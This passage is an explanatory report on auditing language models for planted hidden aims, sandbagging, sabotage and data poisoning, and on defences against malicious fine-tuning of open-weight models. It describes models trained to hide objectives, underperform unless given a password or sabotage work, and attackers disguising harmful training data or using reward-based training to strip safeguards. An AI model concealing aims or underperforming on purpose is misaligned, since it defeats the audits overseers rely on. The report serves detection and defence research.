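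One defence, latent adversarial training, did work in the AdvBDGen tests, significantly weakening both kinds of backdoor. It disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. According to the paper, such training often makes models worse at other things, and a weakened backdoor may still work sometimes. A team could reasonably apply it to a model it distrusts without first proving that the model has a backdoor.

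### Exercises with a planted aim

Researchers have tested auditors by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking them to find it. In an early exercise by Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), one group trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to admit doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed.

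In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed badly in some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform on purpose but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The three or four auditors did not know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, they identified one of the two deliberately underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

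The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the right test brought out the full ability of both sabotaging models, and the auditors identified the one they had missed. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so better scores afterwards did not prove sabotage. In the end, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly, the same number as if they had labelled all five as sabotaging.

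Anthropic's auditors did better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual conversations, but the averages hid this because they covered thousands of conversations, many of them slightly odd. The researcher found the other two saboteurs mainly by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

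An automated auditor lets researchers repeat the exercise many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their agent on 56 models that each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools and counted a run as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

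The agent's success rate depended more on how the researchers had planted the behaviour than on most of the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it and had been only lightly trained not to confess. The rate was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from example conversations and had then been trained with KTO not to confess. A malicious annotator or user also teaches by example, so the lower figure is probably the better guide here. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one may do better.

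### Behaviour, internals and training data

Behavioural tests need only access to the chatbot, and in AuditBench they were also the most effective. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts. One tool asked the target to continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation. This exposed a model that gave one company's staff nothing but praise, because the users it invented kept saying they worked there. The method can therefore reveal a condition the auditor would not have guessed. It did not work on Lamerton and Roger's models. Every behavioural method they tried by hand found nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best method succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts.

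Behavioural tests also work better on models that mention their biases in their written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases did this. The rate correlated closely with how often an auditor found the bias from behaviour alone (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). A model that someone has steered by changing labels may not mention its bias.

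Inspecting a model's internals requires its parameters, which customers of commercial chatbots seldom get, and the results are mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those trained with KTO. Taylor and colleagues' auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern such as deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly pointed to one saboteur, but the harmless oddities also triggered them. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which probes detected backdoored models and suggest trying them on their own models, but it is not known whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

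Evidence from training data is the most direct, since it can show what taught the model to misbehave. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a language model rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations for concern, from 1 to 5. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was. A sample of 100 should contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and 3 in the second, so the top rating missed more than half of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that an attacker may be able to teach a model a behaviour using data in which no single example looks suspicious.

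Influence tracing did well in a small test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and picked them out with nearly 100 per cent precision, although openly harmful examples are an easy target. A harder test used preference data that nobody had poisoned on purpose. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that OLMo 2, an open model, would answer dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They compared the internal change behind this behaviour with the change each preference pair would produce, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63 per cent, and retraining with their labels swapped cut it by 78 per cent. These results are strong evidence because they show that the pairs caused the behaviour.

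An auditor should therefore ask for the training data before anything else. But the operator supplies that data, and a malicious operator can leave some of it out. The auditor could retrain a copy on the supplied data and compare it with the finished model, subject by subject. A large gap on one subject would suggest that some data is missing. This is a proposal, and it would be expensive for a large model.

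### What a clean result certifies

| Test | What a clean result supports | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark | The model is about as capable as expected | Steering on one subject; any backdoor |
| Comparison with a vetted baseline, 200 prompts per subject | No shift of about 20 points on the subjects tested | Smaller shifts; subjects nobody listed; steering already in the starting model |
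| 3,000 random answers, none bad | A rate below one in 1,000 on similar prompts, with 95 per cent confidence | Backdoors; slant that the reader doesn't recognise |
| Latent adversarial training | Any backdoor is probably weaker | That one existed, or that it is gone |
| Search by auditors | These people, with this access and time, found nothing | An aim that the model hides well |
| Inspection of internals | No sign of the patterns the probes or tools look for | Patterns nobody trained them on |
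| Screening the training data | No obviously harmful examples in the data supplied | Missing data; examples that look innocent |

The team can calculate an error rate in advance only for the sampling and baseline tests. For a search by auditors, it has to measure the rate by mixing in models with planted aims and counting how many the auditors find, much as it uses gold questions to measure annotators. It needs a fairly large number of these models. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught three saboteurs out of three, but an auditor that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would do that one time in 20. For ten out of ten, the figure is 74 per cent. The planted aims should also be as well hidden as the one the team fears, and the exercise should include honest models, because otherwise an auditor that accuses every model would get a perfect score.

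These results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If the forum team retrains its chatbot every month on new ratings, it has to repeat the tests every month, and it will probably want to focus mostly on the few subjects where somebody would gain from a slanted answer.

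## Denying tools and services to a malicious operator

Gold questions, audit samples and honest logs protect the forum team from people who want to corrupt its classifier, but they don't protect the public from the team itself. If the team's leader wants to flag criticism of the government, the gold questions will remove annotators who refuse to flag it, majority votes will overrule any who remain, and a random audit sample will confirm that the classifier finds criticism reliably. An outside auditor would see only the data and logs that the leader chose to hand over.

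The usual security advice has the same limit. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists ten preventive steps, all of which are for a system's own developer. They include recording where data came from, vetting suppliers, tracking changes to datasets and filtering out anomalous data. A censor who followed them would get a censorship classifier that is hard for dissenting annotators and users to sabotage.

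That leaves the operator's suppliers, including researchers who publish labelling tools, annotation firms, companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data, websites that host models, and developers who publish open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download).

### Who can refuse, and what they can see

Annotation firms probably see the most of an operator's project, because they receive both the labelling guideline and the posts. A firm could ask every customer to say who wrote the posts, what will happen to people whose posts get flagged, and whether those people can appeal. A customer may lie, or hide the purpose by calling the categories "group A" and "group B". Searches found no record of how often annotation firms turn customers away. An operator refused by every firm can still label posts alone with guided search, or have a language model label them.

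A fine-tuning service sees the training data and keeps the finished model, so it can test the model and cut off access later. It can also apply defences during or after training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that these defences need a provider who controls the training, so nobody can impose them on someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

A service could look for reversed preference data by applying the test proposed for dishonest platforms to its customers. It would run a reward model trained on honest data over a customer's comparisons and check whether most of the labels conflict with the model's scores. This check is also only a proposal, and a customer may have a good reason to reverse the labels, such as building a detector of harmful answers.

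Hossain and colleagues cite research in which customers got harmful training data past a service's filters by disguising it or mixing a little of it with harmless data. A filter that looks for dangerous content would also miss a censor's undisguised data, which would consist of ordinary political posts marked "remove" or "keep".

A website that hosts models has access to the files and whatever description the uploader wrote. It can test a model and delete it, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. An operator who builds a classifier for private use doesn't need a host.

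Developers of open-weight models have to act before release. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main options and how each can fail. Meta gave its Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but someone leaked it and copies appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Licences such as OpenRAIL forbid defamation, disinformation and other harmful uses, but the developer has to identify the offender, who may live in a country that won't enforce the licence. Anyone who can edit the code can delete a filter that scans the model's output.

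Access limits also work only if every developer with a similar model adopts them, and the same is true of limits set by other suppliers. Suppose 20 firms offer a service and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing a particular customer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Firms could share the names of customers they refused, but a mistaken refusal would then count against an honest customer at every firm.

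Governments can require suppliers to withhold tools. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2020 US export rule on what is essentially a human-in-the-loop tool: software that lets people identify objects in satellite and similar images, then trains a neural network on positive and negative examples. The rule applies only to programs that meet four detailed criteria. It does not cover general-purpose models, and someone has since used open-source software to adapt a general-purpose image model to satellite pictures. US controls on advanced chips may slow an operator who wants to train a large model from scratch, but adapting an existing one takes much less hardware.

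| Supplier | What it can see | What it can block | How an operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who publish tools | Almost nothing after release | The release itself, or parts of it | Use another tool, or label at random |
| Annotation firms | Guideline, posts and labels | The labelling work | Disguise the purpose, label alone, or use a language model |
| Fine-tuning services | Training data and the finished model | Training, and later access | Disguise the data, or retrain an open-weight model |
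| Model hosts | Uploaded files and descriptions | Downloads from their own site | Share copies elsewhere, or keep the model private |
| Developers of open-weight models | Applications for access, if they require them | Access before release | Use a leaked copy or another developer's model |

An operator with a laptop, an open-weight model and a few days may be able to build a text classifier without the cooperation of any of these suppliers. Refusals matter more when the operator needs people with scarce expertise, such as annotators who can read a persecuted group's dialect.

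### The dual-use checklist

Researchers have to decide which tools to release before they know who will use them. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) contains a checklist to help researchers in natural language processing (computing with human language) make that decision. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technology and research developed without harmful intent.

The checklist is based on an online survey from 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished, mostly academics in Europe and North America. Dual use was somewhat or very important to the work of 77 per cent, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8 per cent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer, and 22.7 per cent said they mainly tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about the support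 they got from their institutions.

The sample is small, and Kaffee and colleagues suspect that people who cared about misuse were more likely to finish the survey. If so, the share of researchers who take no steps may be higher than 31.8 per cent.

The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily others could misuse the tasks they worked on. Information retrieval and text mining, which would normally include topic modelling, had the lowest average at 2.7, although respondents named surveillance as its main danger. Some averages are based on as few as three answers, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, the low score suggests that people who build tools for sorting documents may not think of them as dangerous.

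The table applies shortened versions of the eight questions to an interactive topic model. The answers are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Question | Likely answer for an interactive topic model |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use? | Yes: exploring large collections of documents |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes: finding out what a population complains about |
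| Could it have a military use? | Yes: sorting intercepted messages |
| Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group? | Yes: finding a banned group's posts |
| Could someone use it to manipulate people? | Indirectly: finding the subjects that divide them |
| Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | Depends on the team |
| Did your institution's ethics training cover misuse? | Depends on the institution |
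| Did an ethics board review it for dual use and approve it? | Probably not |

Most ethics boards look at harm to the people who take part in a study, not at harm to society, so the answer to the last question would often be no, even at a careful university. The questions about surveillance and oppression are too broad, because almost any tool that sorts text would get a yes. The checklist also has no question about how much a tool adds to what an operator could already do, so a researcher still has to judge that.

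Kaffee and colleagues' definition of harm concentrates on violence rather than sanction, which they describe as violence that people in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking a rule. A state that punishes illegal criticism could therefore call its censorship a sanction, although the survey's respondents listed censorship as a harm and the checklist includes a question about government surveillance. The definition also excludes tools whose main purpose is harmful, because dual use means reusing something that began with a different purpose, so it does not cover a malicious operator's own project.

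Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point for discussion and acknowledge the criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who make software. It is probably most useful for deciding what to leave out of a release. A team could publish an interactive topic model but withhold a classifier already trained to find one group's posts, since the classifier would save an operator all of the labelling.

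### Four conditions for a model that resists retraining

Developers of open-weight models lose control of them on release, so some researchers have tried to make the models themselves resist harmful fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what such a defence has to achieve. They assume the attacker has the resources to retrain an existing model but not to build one from scratch.

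The main condition is resistance. If *f* measures how harmful the model is after *t* steps of hostile training and φ is the most harm the defender will accept, strong resistance means

f(model after t steps) ≤ φ for every t

Weak resistance requires a model to withstand harmful training only until the attacker's budget runs out. A defence that fails after 10,000 training steps would be good enough against an attacker who can run only 1,000.

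The defence must also leave the model about as good at harmless tasks as it was before, a condition Rosati and colleagues call stability. It must generalise to harmful examples the defender has never seen, because an attacker will not use the same ones as the defender. A final, optional condition is trainability, meaning people can still teach the model harmless new tasks. Without it, honest users would have a reason to work out how to remove the defence and might publish the method.

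These four conditions cover supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains on example answers. Rosati and colleagues leave out attacks that use preference data or reinforcement learning, so a defence could meet all four and still fail against an operator who reverses preference labels.

### Making harmful labels less useful

Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models come closest to addressing the cost of labelling. Kirk and colleagues' simulations found that much of the saving in labels came from using a pretrained model. The aim of a self-destructing model is to take that saving away for one harmful task. The measure of success is

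improvement with n labels = best score starting from the released model − best score starting from an untrained model

If training on 100 labels brings the released model to 80 per cent accuracy and an untrained one to 60, downloading the released model gives the attacker a 20-point advantage. A perfect defence reduces that advantage to zero.

The training software repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model on the harmful task. It then changes the model's original parameters so that the simulated retraining works poorly, while keeping performance on a permitted task high.

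Henderson and colleagues tested the method on short professional biographies, trying to block a model from learning to identify a person's gender while still letting it identify their profession. They first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples. After the defence, an attacker who tried 50 training set-ups did about as well with the protected model as with an untrained one. An older method, which removes information without imitating later retraining, had no noticeable effect.

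The test used a very small language model and one pair of tasks. The developer needs to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it, so the method could not block a search for slang that doesn't exist yet. The method protects by making the attacker collect more labels, so cheaper labelling weakens it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that when data is cheap or plentiful, even an untrained model may learn the task.

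### Blocking harmful rewards

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's answers, not example answers. Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, used it to attack three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a scoring model that rewarded harmful detail. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, the models scored at most 0.3 before the attack and between 7.3 and 9.0 after 200 steps. The paper's claim that safety collapses within 50 steps holds for two of the models, but the third, Qwen2.5-7B, had reached only 2.5 by then.

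Cao's defence, reward neutralisation, trains the model in advance to refuse in a few words, with no explanation. The attack uses GRPO, which gives the model a prompt, collects several answers, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all 16 answers are equally short refusals, they all get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from. After 200 steps, the protected models scored 1.8, 2.0 and 0.0.

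The defence depends on the model almost never giving a partly helpful answer, because training could build on it. An attack that produced 16 answers at each of 200 steps would collect 3,200 answers. If the model gave a partly helpful answer once in 1,000 times on average, the attack would have a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one. Protecting against longer attacks would require an even lower rate.

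Training may also have damaged the models. In the only pair of sample answers Cao prints, taken after 185 steps, the attacked model's answer is mostly repetitive nonsense, and the protected model's is a meaningless phrase rather than a clear refusal. Cao did not measure whether either model could still do ordinary tasks, so the results don't show whether the models remained stable or trainable. The tests covered two kinds of harm, with separate training for each. They included only reinforcement-learning attacks, but an operator could instead train a model on harmful example answers.

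### Tests across many models

Hossain and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that current defences fail. They ran nine kinds of tampering, some hostile and some well-meant, on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, software tried 40 set-ups and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth.

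They rated answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model, protected or not, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks badly damaged the model. One cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59 to 18 per cent, and a model that damaged might comply with a dangerous request but give little useful help.

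Protecting one model with a training method called TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

Some defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to at most 64 training steps, with 2 per cent harmful data. After they adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score stayed at 0.82 or above for every version of the two defences they adjusted. Such defences might stop an operator who makes only a limited attempt or tampers by accident, but not one who keeps trying.

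In preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, training on only 64 harmful examples gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93. Restricting labelling tools would hardly hinder an operator who needs to collect so few examples.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best evidence for tamper resistance comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about subjects related to biological weapons before training a model, instead of teaching it to refuse. A quick keyword search found documents with two or more terms from a list, and in some versions a classifier then decided which of these to remove. The strictest version removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

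O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The researchers report that earlier defences withstood several hundred steps at most. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. Retraining on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid a defence that they had added after training as a comparison.

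This is consistent with the failures that Hossain and colleagues found, because they tested only defences based on refusal. A model that has learned to refuse probably still has the knowledge, which a little retraining can bring out, whereas a model that never saw the text has to learn the subject. But the filtered models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

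Filtering seems to suit harms that depend on specialist knowledge. A classifier that finds criticism of the government mostly needs knowledge of ordinary language and politics, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for everyone.

| Defence | Resistance in tests | Effect on ordinary abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing model (Henderson and colleagues) | Gender task no easier than with an untrained model | Profession task preserved; other tasks untested |
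| Reward neutralisation (Cao) | Harm score of 2.0 or less after 200 steps of reinforcement learning | Not measured |
| Refusal-based defences (Hossain and colleagues) | None withstood the full set of attacks | Large losses with some defences |
| Filtered pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 steps; failed against retraining combined with supplied information | No loss found |

### Standards and law

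Many standards assume that the operator's purpose is legitimate, as NIST's definition of poisoning does. NIST's broader framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act is legally binding (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024, *Ethics Whitepaper*). *Ethics Whitepaper* recommends ethics boards and internal audits, and suggests asking at the start how people could abuse a system. These measures are sensible for a well-meaning organisation, but a malicious one would appoint its own board, which would be unlikely to stop it.

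The AI Act deals with corrupted training and harmful purposes in different articles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Many systems used in hiring, education and policing are high-risk, but a forum's moderation classifier probably would not be. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

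Article 5 applies to the operator's purpose, regardless of who labelled the data or how honestly they did it. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring, and systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer people's political opinions or religion. An operator could therefore protect its training data as carefully as Article 15 requires and still violate Article 5.

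The list of bans leaves gaps. Chakraborty and colleagues' classifier infers political leanings from Twitter activity, not from faces or voices, so the ban on biometric inference would not cover it, though data-protection law might. A classifier that only deletes criticism of the government does not clearly match any of the banned practices. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and some censors would describe their work in those terms. The Act can do little about an operator with no connection to the European Union.

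A supplier can still cite the law as a reason to refuse a customer. A labelling firm in Europe could require customers to declare in writing that their project falls outside Article 5. The declaration wouldn't stop a customer determined to lie, but it would make it harder for them to claim later that nobody had raised the question.

### What restrictions cost everyone else

Methods that save work for a censor also save work for people who moderate forums, study propaganda or audit models. If researchers stopped publishing the tools, a government could still pay people to label randomly chosen examples, but a volunteer group looking for threats against its members would be far more likely to give up.

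Open-weight models similarly help defenders, who can retrain and test them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making such models safe, and also notes that open weights allow more open research and testing. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models because they could download and retrain them. Xiao and Aranguri needed an open model to trace a behaviour back to its preference data.

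This argument is weaker where a single success could kill many people, as with biological weapons. The benefit to small research groups may not outweigh that risk, but filtering offers a compromise. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, so other researchers can study nearly everything about them except the knowledge that was filtered out.

Henderson and colleagues add a political argument for technical barriers. If people regularly turn open models to harmful uses, regulators may restrict access to all of them, because that is the tool available to them. A barrier that makes misuse harder without preventing it could therefore help keep models open.

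Suppliers of labelling tools will usually do less damage by refusing particular customers than by withholding the tool from everyone. A firm can turn away a customer that is tracking a banned religious group and still sell the same software to a hospital. Refusing customers based on their purpose takes more work, because someone has to ask what each project is for and check the answer. A supplier who publishes free software can't do this at all.
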